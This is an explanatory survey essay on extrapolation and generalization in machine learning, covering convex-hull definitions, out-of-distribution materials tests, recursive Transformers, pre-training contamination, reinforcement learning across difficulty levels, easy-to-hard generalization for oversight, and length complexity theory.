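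The definition stops being useful for photographs, which consist of thousands of numbers each. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that in more than 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. A point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in even one direction, and a space with many dimensions has a great many directions. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, the threshold has more than 450 digits, and the training set has 50,000 images.

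Perhaps a trained network rearranges the images so that new ones do fall between old ones. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with ResNet18, an image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, or features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Test images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
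| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

By this definition, the usual in-range test on photographs is already an extrapolation test, and networks do very well on it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether test data lie inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will generalize.

The problem can arise even in two dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which defines extrapolation by the hull, gives the example of points on a circle. A new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of the others, unless it coincides with one of them. But if 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a new point on the circle is at most about 0.000005 outside the hull, which is too little to make it a hard case.

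An obvious fix is to measure how far a case lies outside the convex hull of the training images. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, did this for CIFAR-10 and found every test image outside the hull, at distances between 1% and 27% of its diameter. These distances are large enough to affect classification. When the researchers replaced each test image with the nearest point on the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. However, the distance depends on how the image is represented. The most distant images in pixel space were mostly those with a lot of black or white in them, while the most distant in the network's own features may simply have had little in common with the training images.

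### Materials that only look new

The opposite mistake is to call a test set new just because a person can name something missing from the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 such test sets in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. For each one, they trained models without a whole family of materials, such as everything that contains magnesium or everything with a certain crystal symmetry, and then tested the models on that family. Most of their analysis concerns formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when a material forms from its elements.

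The study scored each model with R², computed from the model's own predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The best model, a neural network called ALIGNN, scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left out one element from the Materials Project database. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so on 68%. Tests that left out a crystal symmetry were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every test that left out a space group, the narrowest type of symmetry class.

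The same held-out materials can resemble the training data for one model but not for another, depending on how each model represents elements. Most of these models describe an element by properties such as its place in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. On those properties, magnesium lies among elements in the training data, even when the data include no examples of magnesium itself. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads descriptions of crystals, receives each element's name as a separate symbol with no such information. It did well on the ordinary test but worst of all the models on most of the tests that left out an element.

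Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test data: data that are statistically out of distribution, because some property is distributed differently than in the training set, and data that lie outside the region the training set covers in the model's representation. To tell them apart, they reduced each model's representation to two dimensions and measured how densely the training data filled the area around each test material. The table gives examples from different databases and models.

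| Materials left out of training | Share in regions that the training data cover |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The map separated easy materials from hard ones. When oxygen was missing from training, R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds in covered regions and close to 0 for the rest. But density only roughly predicted the error on an individual material. Flattening data into a map can also hide extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to flatten the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. All eight made corners appear to lie between other corners. Li and colleagues used a different method, UMAP, and measured density rather than position relative to the hull, but their map could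 still make some new materials look similar to the training data.

Outside the regions the training data covered, more data barely helped and sometimes made predictions worse. For fluorine compounds, predictions were already poor with 100 training materials and got worse with 100,000. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training materials multiplied the average error by five, because the model increasingly overestimated their energies. The error on ordinary in-range tests kept falling, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the extra data were helping.

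### Are five elements more than four?

One of these tests does have a complexity variable, the number of elements in a material. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), whom Li and colleagues cite, trained their networks only on materials with up to four elements. The networks did well on materials with five or more, which the researchers presented as an emergent ability of deep learning, meaning one that appears only at a large enough scale.

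Critics replied that there is good physical reason to expect this success, because the interactions in a material with many elements can be inferred from materials with fewer elements. Simple decision-tree methods could succeed too. Li and colleagues add that the training data cover 92% of the test materials in the sense above, that the error on these materials was lower than on the ordinary in-range test, and that this error fell steadily as the training set grew, with no sudden improvement at any size.

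These findings are strong evidence against emergence, and they show that the number of elements is a poor measure of difficulty here. The further claim that the models only interpolated is less secure, because the critics explain how success is possible without showing that it is trivial. If a model learns how elements interact from small combinations and applies this correctly to larger ones, it is doing something much like learning addition from short sums. The 200 facts of column addition all occur in two-digit sums, yet few people would describe correct addition of 20-digit numbers as mere interpolation.

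### New as a whole, familiar in every part

Yang, Li and colleagues make this distinction measurable in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026). They trained Transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here the steps give 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7.

The study compared a standard model with a recursive one. The standard model writes all its steps in one sequence and can look back at all of them. The recursive model starts a new, empty sequence for each subproblem, solves it there, and returns only the answer to the sequence that needed it. Both models used the same six-layer design and were trained on the same calculations.

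For the length test, the complexity variable was the number of tokens in the full working, and the cut-off was 595. This number can differ from the length of the expression, since a short expression can call a function that repeats itself many times. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Length of working, as a multiple of the cut-off | Recursive | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
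| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5–3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A calculation three times as long as any in training is new as a whole, but the text available to the model at each step may match text from training. If the model's next symbol depends only on that text, and the model was right on it in training, then it is also right wherever the same text appears, however long or deep the calculation is. This guarantee doesn't cover subproblems that never occurred in training.

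Accuracy finally dropped in the last group, where some pages were longer than the longest page in training, which had 115 tokens. Accuracy was 85.0% instead of 76.4% among calculations that stayed within that limit on every page, so longer pages explain part of the drop. The smallest length group contained only 72 expressions, so differences of this size are imprecise. A low error rate per page could explain much of the rest of the drop. One of the worked examples takes 100 tokens and 11 pages, and at that rate a calculation five times the cut-off fills about 330 pages. One mistake per 2,000 pages would then reduce accuracy to 85%.

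In the depth test, the training problems had at most ten levels of nested subproblems. No page in the deeper test calculations was longer than the longest page in training, and the recursive model's accuracy stayed high throughout.

The standard model's collapse is harder to interpret. Both models used learned absolute positions. The recursive model restarts its position count on every page, but the standard model soon reaches positions it wasn't trained on. The length test can't show whether the standard model failed because of these positions or for the reason Yang and colleagues favour, which is that the full working contains patterns that happen to match the answer in training.

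A second set of experiments supports their explanation more directly. In one, a subproblem returns a digit z, and the model must work out the last digit of z⁴ + y. During training, y was always chosen to make the answer equal z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ ends in 1 and y is 2, so the answer is 3. In the test, y could be any digit. If y is 5, the right answer is 6, but the standard model still has the 3 in its earlier working. It gave z as its answer in 92.7% of test cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive model has only the final digit of z⁴ on the page where it adds y, and it was right in 87.3%. Every part of the test problems was familiar, but the standard model's working also included z, which no longer reliably matched the answer.

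Whether a case is new therefore depends on both the case and the model's input at each step. Compound divergence is calculated only from the parts and combinations in the data, so it would be the same for both models.

### When nobody knows the training range

Yang and colleagues could list every page in their training data, but developers of pre-trained language models usually can't, because those models have trained on a huge amount of text from the internet. If someone then trains such a model on sums of up to 15 digits, the limit applies only to that last stage, and the model may have seen longer sums earlier.

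The held-out cases in COGS, a dataset that pairs sentences with logical formulas, are probably not all new to a pre-trained network. According to *COGS* (2020), the paper that introduced it, the combinations of words and grammatical roles in the generalization set never occur in the training set. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training set, but as an object in test sentences such as "The girl saw the hedgehog". Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, reached about 83% on the generalization set with a pre-trained T5. But "hedgehog" is an ordinary English word, and T5's pre-training text almost certainly includes sentences that use it as an object.

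In 2022, researchers repeated the test after replacing the controlled words. In one version they used invented strings of letters, such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in the pre-training text. In another they added new symbols to the model's vocabulary. They also tested the same words in new sentences where the words kept their training roles, to see how much of any drop in performance came from the words being unfamiliar.

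| Controlled words | Whole generalization set | Words in new roles | Words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New symbols, random starting values | 32% | 37% | 79% |

Earlier exposure clearly raised the published score, which dropped by 14 to 19 points with invented strings. In the last two columns, though, the model did about as badly with invented strings in familiar roles as in new ones, so the main problem was probably the unfamiliar words and not the loss of sentences that had shown "hedgehog" as an object. With new symbols, however, accuracy was 79% in familiar roles and only 37% in new ones, so the model did fail to carry a word from one role to another.

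Pre-training could even be a disadvantage. When the controlled words were new symbols, a small T5 without pre-training scored 75%, while the fully pre-trained version scored 28%. This may be partly because the new symbols start with random values, which fit badly into a vocabulary already trained on a trillion tokens. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in the same way and confirmed the main pattern, as scores fell sharply for pre-trained models but not for the others.

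Earlier exposure to the words can't fully explain why pre-training helps either. Orhan found that models pre-trained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also beat models trained from scratch on COGS and SCAN, which are both in English. Pre-training on protein sequences mostly made results worse.

Similar doubts apply to models that match images with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built a test in which they knew which pairings of objects and properties had occurred in training. Accuracy fell steadily from pairings fully covered in training to pairings not covered at all. Standard tests mix the two, so a method can raise its score by improving accuracy on pairings that appeared in training.

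When we don't know what a pre-trained model was trained on, its successes are harder to interpret than its failures. If it adds 20-digit numbers correctly, its training data may have included many such sums, but previous exposure can hardly explain why a model would get them all wrong, as Nogueira and colleagues' T5 models did.

### Building the range from the start

One way to be certain of a network's training range is to control every stage of its training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with models of 100 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. They generated all the training text themselves, as word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. They measured complexity by the number of arithmetic operations in a problem, and pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.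 A program removed exact duplicates within and between the training and test sets, and an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

They reported how often a model solved a problem on one attempt, and how often it solved it at least once in 128 attempts. The second score can be high even for a weak model. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts 72% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72). A model that scores near zero even on this measure practically lacks the ability. After pre-training, the models solved nearly everything in the training range by this measure, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20.

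The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They tried it on four ranges of difficulty:

- **7 to 10 operations.** The model already solved these problems, and the reward soon levelled off.
- **9 to 12 operations.** The reward rose substantially, which indicates that the model was still learning.
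- **11 to 14 operations.** The 128-attempt score improved both on these problems and on those with 15 to 20 operations.
- **17 to 20 operations.** The reward levelled off again, presumably because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the model's score when it had one attempt but never when it had 128, so the training made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

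Some earlier studies found that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities, while others found that it only sharpens them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the studies disagree because they tested different kinds of problems. Reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when it trains on problems that pre-training did not cover well but that the model can occasionally solve.

The cut-off for extrapolation has to take every stage of training into account. Zhang and colleagues define it as the highest number of operations from any stage. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, only the improvement on problems with 15 to 20 counts as extrapolation. Someone who knew only the pre-training data would put the cut-off at 10 and mistake better scores on the 11 to 14 range for extrapolation.

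Another of their experiments shows how precisely one needs to know the training data. Pre-training included problems at every level up to 20 operations in one setting, such as the zoo, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but at 1% it succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations. Hardly anyone outside the company behind a commercial model could tell whether a setting made up 0.1% or 1% of its pre-training data.

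### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem seems to avoid this problem, because no training set can contain an answer that nobody has found. The best recent example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that all its three-part conditions hold. The hypothesis said that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, and is at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

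The exponential time hypothesis says that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, 2026, that its AI had found and the program Lean had checked. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input.

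This proof is about as new as an answer can be, and it rules out the idea that such models can only return what somebody has already written. It is not an extrapolation test, though, because nobody controlled a cut-off in the training data. Proof length could serve as the complexity variable, but the longest proofs in the models' training data are not public. The measure is also unstable. According to Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the problem's measured complexity would have fallen even though the problem was the same. The proof may also combine familiar techniques in a new way.

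Any calculator can produce the answer to a 20-digit sum, but if the tester controlled all the training data and limited it to 15-digit sums, the test is exactly five digits above the cut-off. The tester can also generate thousands of similar sums and calculate an error rate. A single famous open problem gives no error rate, and solved problems attract far more attention than failed attempts. To calculate an error rate for open problems, a developer would have to choose a list in advance and report every attempt. That rate would measure how often the model finds new answers, but showing whether those answers were more complex than anything it had trained on would still require a separate record of its training data.

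## Does training language models on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

Developers train language models on answers that people have written or graded, and people grade hard questions less reliably than easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people who hold or are working towards a doctorate get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. AI safety researchers expect the problem to grow as models take on work that nobody can check. One possible solution is to train models only on tasks that people can grade. This would require easy-to-hard generalization, which means that a model trained only on easy tasks also performs hard ones correctly.

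*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from safety research. Developers might want an AI agent to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can grade such designs reliably, so the developers might instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. But to measure how well this training carries over to designing experiments, they would have to grade the designs, which they can't do reliably.

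Researchers therefore use hard tasks with known answers as a stand-in, leaving those answers out of training and using them only to score the model. This tests extrapolation with difficulty as the complexity variable. Unlike the number of digits in a sum, difficulty has no agreed measure, and the results so far conflict.

### Three studies that disagree

Hase and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training examples at all. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training also provides:

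supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If accuracy on hard questions is 50% without examples, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training provides 80% of the gain from hard training.

The main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, and the questions covered school science, college science, trivia and arithmetic word problems. Training often consisted of just eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. With this method, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on each of six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

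Hase and colleagues suggest that ten easy examples draw out knowledge of college science that a model already has from pre-training, rather than teaching it the subject. Easy data can even be the better choice if hard questions are mislabelled more often. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard data. However, the researchers could not rule out that the test questions were in Llama-2's pre-training data.

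In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and tested them on 500 problems from all levels. They trained both generators, which write solutions, and reward models, which score them. They expected reward models to carry over better to hard problems because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

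Training on easy problems carried over to hard ones when the reward model helped to choose among many solutions from the same generator. Votes weighted by its scores beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. Similarly, in programming, a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. Of the programs it chose, 10.7% were fully correct, compared with 6.0% when the generator wrote a single program.

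The best-known result comes from using the reward model to train the generator further by reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But the scores by level show that most of the gain was on easy problems.

| Training (7 billion weights) | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions from all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
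| Solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

On the hard levels, reinforcement learning raised the score from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. This small gain is weak evidence that reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on easy problems makes a generator much better at hard ones. However, the model trained on all levels did no better on the hard problems, which is good evidence that a model doesn't need to train on human solutions to them.

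Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They had each model attempt 7,473 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset several times, ranked the problems by how often it failed, and used reinforcement learning to train it on a tenth of them. The table shows the gain on the ordinary GSM8K test, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
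|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The training method, GRPO, explains much of this. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that score better than the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to strengthen. For a group of G answers, each with probability p of being right, the chance of a mixed group is

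1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.99. The model therefore soon learns little from easy problems. A problem that it solves 1% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 99% of the time. The "hardest" problems helped because they were grade-school problems that these models could sometimes solve. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker, so it could still learn from even the easiest tenth.

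The study also doesn't test what safety researchers need to know, because its training used correct answers to the hard problems, which people would lack in the cases that concern them, and its main test was no harder than the training data. Pikus and colleagues ran one harder test, 15 questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Given eight attempts per question, Qwen3-4B solved five questions (33.3%) before training and six (40.0%) after training on the hardest tenth.

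### Difficulty as measured by thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human ratings of difficulty were one reason for the conflict. They replaced them with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that treats each language model as a student. It gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

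P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. For two models and three questions, the formula gives:

| | Easy question (β = −1) | Medium question (β = 1) | Hard question (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Stronger model (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% | 27% |

Researchers start with a record of right and wrong answers, and a program finds the model abilities and question difficulties that best explain it. A question that even strong models miss gets a high β. The formula assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. If every model has answered every question, it ranks questions by the share of models that got them wrong, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the exact formula. Kordi and colleagues tried versions with extra terms, such as one for guessing, but these could give odd results. One version put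 questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale.

The answers came from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets. The datasets cover school science (ARC), grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), reasoning puzzles (BBH), the hardest level of MATH, and questions about long stories (MuSR). The rankings barely changed when only a quarter of the models were used, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998.

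The rankings correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The highest correlations were 0.56, with answer length in MATH, and 0.49, with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. But in MATH the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08, and in MMLU-Pro the correlation with answer length was −0.28. A 3rd-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, while a college question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest tenth.

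Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the correct answers from one bin at a time. They then tested each trained model on the other nine bins and compared its results with those of the same model before training.

Training helped most in neighbouring difficulty bins and less as the gap between the training and test bins grew. With a large enough gap, training could leave the model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, for example, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. The same happened in the other direction on BBH, where models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones.

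Training on ARC made almost no difference anywhere, while training on GSM8K carried over moderately well in Qwen models but hardly at all in most Llama models. Individual results are imprecise because a MuSR bin has only about 75 questions and the researchers used a single seed. The decline with distance is more reliable because it appeared in both model families and across their sizes.

### Do the different measures explain the conflict?

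If human ratings poorly predict which questions are hard for models, a set of "easy" questions will include many that are hard for models. Training on that set would cover most of the range of difficulty for models, so success on "hard" questions would be unsurprising. Kordi and colleagues offer this as one reason earlier studies may have overestimated how well training carries over.

A mismatch between what humans and models find difficult is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every human measure, so those measures captured something that affects models' performance. The results were also similar with a model-based measure, which rated questions by how badly smaller models predicted the answers. Pikus and colleagues also used a model-based measure, and their results were very different from those of Kordi and colleagues.

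How well the two kinds of difficulty agree also depends on the questions. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and difficulty estimated from the answers of 35 models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the typical difficulty for models generally rises with MATH's five human-assigned levels, though difficulty varies widely within the harder levels. Kordi and colleagues could not have seen this trend, because all their MATH questions came from level 5.

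Two other differences between the studies probably matter at least as much. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had no special training in answering questions, so a few examples of any difficulty could help it a lot. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so there was less untapped ability for easy examples to bring out. The studies also trained their models differently, and adjusting all of a model's weights on a narrow set of questions can damage abilities it already had.

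The studies also use different baselines. Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. If hard training raised accuracy by two points and easy training by 1.6, the Hase study would correctly report that easy training recovered 80% of the gain from hard training, and the Kordi study would correctly report almost no gain.

Human difficulty ratings also appear to reflect something that language models represent internally. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. These probes are simple formulas that predict a property of a question from a network's internal activity. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty based on how often people solve a problem, compared with a best result of 0.58 for difficulty based on how often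 models solve it. As a small model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for model difficulty became less accurate.

Lugoloobi and Russell found human-rated difficulty more clearly encoded than difficulty derived from models' own results, which counts against treating human difficulty as irrelevant to models. The comparison is imperfect because the human ratings are for problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, while the model ratings are for problems from GSM8K. Competition problems probably vary more in difficulty, which would make them easier to rank. A probe's success also doesn't show that training on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

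### Tasks with a known number of steps

Researchers can avoid ratings by generating problems that need a known amount of reasoning. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, gave models a list of equations and asked for the value of one variable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the final answer and its format. They then tested it on problems of complexity 15.

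| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model that never trained on problems above complexity 10 beat the one that trained only on the test level by almost 39 points. In a second experiment, the researchers also controlled the pre-training, limiting it to simpler problems. At complexity 20, accuracy was 43.2% after training on that level alone and 78.7% after training on levels 1 to 17. Including simple problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, so greater variety doesn't fully explain the benefit.

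They also use a simpler task to prove why this can happen. The model sees two chains of points connected by arrows, starts somewhere on one of them, and must reach the end of that chain. Before training, it moves forward slightly more often than backward and sometimes jumps elsewhere. After a long jump, it is equally likely to finish at the end of either chain. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly make such a jump, so the reward is close to random and the model learns almost nothing from it. If it starts near the end, it often arrives without jumping, and the reward then favours moving forward. Once the model has learned to do that reliably, it can follow a chain from any starting point.

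With enough examples that start near the end of the chain, training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length. The proof covers only a simplified one-layer Transformer and assumes the slight initial bias toward moving forward.

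In the experiments with equations, however, training only on very simple problems also failed. This fits with Pikus and colleagues' results better than the two papers' titles suggest. Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found with controlled pre-training. Those are the hardest problems in the set for a model that already does well on grade-school arithmetic, but the shorter ones for a model that rarely gets through 15 steps.

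Hard problems alone can work, but at a higher cost. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models to pick which of four statements follows from a set of facts and rules, and controlled the depth D of the proof. The number of training steps T needed for 90% accuracy followed a power law:

T ∝ Dᵞ

In one version of the task, doubling the depth multiplied the training needed by about 2.5 when the depth increased gradually during training (γ = 1.33), 3.2 with an even mix of depths (γ = 1.70), and 5.1 with only the deepest problems (γ = 2.36). Models trained on a mix of depths could also handle proofs somewhat deeper than any in training, but even those trained on the deepest mixes were close to guessing at about three times their training depth.

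The gap between training and test difficulty also mattered on Rubik's Cube. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a model solved 45% of cubes scrambled with five rotations after training on cubes scrambled with three, but only 12% after training on cubes scrambled with one. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies a different kind of training, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own attempts. It reports that using only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally gave worse results than a mix.

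The method a model learns may matter more than the number of steps it has practised. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) contrasts enumeration, which tries candidate answers one at a time, with derivation, which uses the structure of the problem to rule out many at once. If each derivation step halves the number of candidates, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the number of steps from about 10 to 20, while enumeration may need a million tries instead of a thousand. Both methods can work equally well on easy problems, but only derivation remains practical on hard ones. In the paper's experiments, adding a training task less like the test problems improved test performance because the task encouraged a more effective strategy.

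### What the stand-in leaves out

The hard problems in all these studies have answers that someone could check. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, which may differ in kind from the test problems. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether a large body of research shows that a new model is safe. Ten papers might each look convincing but share a mistaken assumption, and an agent that treated them as independent would be far too confident. It's hard to see how training on mathematics problems, at any level, would teach an agent to notice the shared assumption.

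Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to imitate three ways in which real ungradable tasks may differ from the usual tests:

- Something other than truth may stand out more. In one dataset, the prompt mentions that a character agrees with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. A method that has learned to detect agreement instead of correctness will often pick the wrong one.
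- The available examples may be very unbalanced. Almost all the computer commands that a monitor sees will be harmless, for instance, even though its purpose is to find the malicious ones.
- Some questions may have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, on which a good method should report low confidence.

Canavan and colleagues tested an easy-to-hard method, which trains a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and several methods that use no labels. None performed reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only in part. The easy training data differed much more from the test questions than in most of the other studies, so a wider range of easy tasks might do better. But in early tests, adding more sets of simple statements left performance about the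 same.

Bowkis and colleagues propose stand-ins that are closer to the real problem, such as tasks that experts can grade but other people can't, or research questions settled only after the model's training data ended. A tester could train the model on labels that non-experts can provide, then check its answers against the experts' verdict or the later research.

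## What does success at one level say about higher levels?

Suppose a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits gets every test sum right at every length up to 60 digits. This doesn't show that it can add 200-digit numbers. A network that adds only the last 60 digits of each number would produce the same test results but fail on every longer sum.

Real networks can fail in a similar way. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes networks trained to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with at most 21 a's in training. The best network accepted every correct string with up to 72 a's and first failed at 73, so a test that stopped at 60 would have found no errors. The network had learned to count, but its count was slightly inexact. It gave some probability to the string ending one b too early, and from 73 a's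 onwards it accepted strings with a missing b.

A tester can estimate a network's score at higher levels by making an assumption about how errors arise. If the adder makes no mistakes on 1,000 sums of 60 digits, its error rate at that length is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If each digit also has the same independent chance of error, the network should get at least 0.997^(200/60), or about 99%, of 200-digit sums right. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption about errors, which the leaking counter violates because its error grew with length.

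### Length complexity

If a network could be computing any function at all, no amount of testing at short lengths would be enough. Theorists therefore limit the size of the rule. A rule here answers yes or no to every string, and its size is the length of its shortest description in some fixed language. One such language is C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define the length complexity of all rules of size at most c:

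N(c) = the smallest n such that any two different rules of size at most c disagree on some string of length n or less

Suppose the target and the network's rule both have size at most c. If they agree on every string up to length N(c), they are the same rule, so they agree at every length, including 200. If the strings are all shorter than N(c), two different rules within the size limit give the same answers on all of them, and a learner that picks one is wrong whenever the other is the target. N(c) is always finite because only finitely many descriptions have size at most c.

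Take two rules for strings of a's and b's:

Rule A: the string has at least 1 a.

Rule B: the string has at least 1 a and at most 60 a's.

They agree on every string of up to 60 symbols and first disagree on a string of 61 a's. Replacing 60 with 999,999 makes the description only four characters longer but moves the first disagreement to length 1,000,000. A limit with k digits can postpone the disagreement to length 10ᵏ, so N(c) grows at least exponentially in any language that can express such limits.

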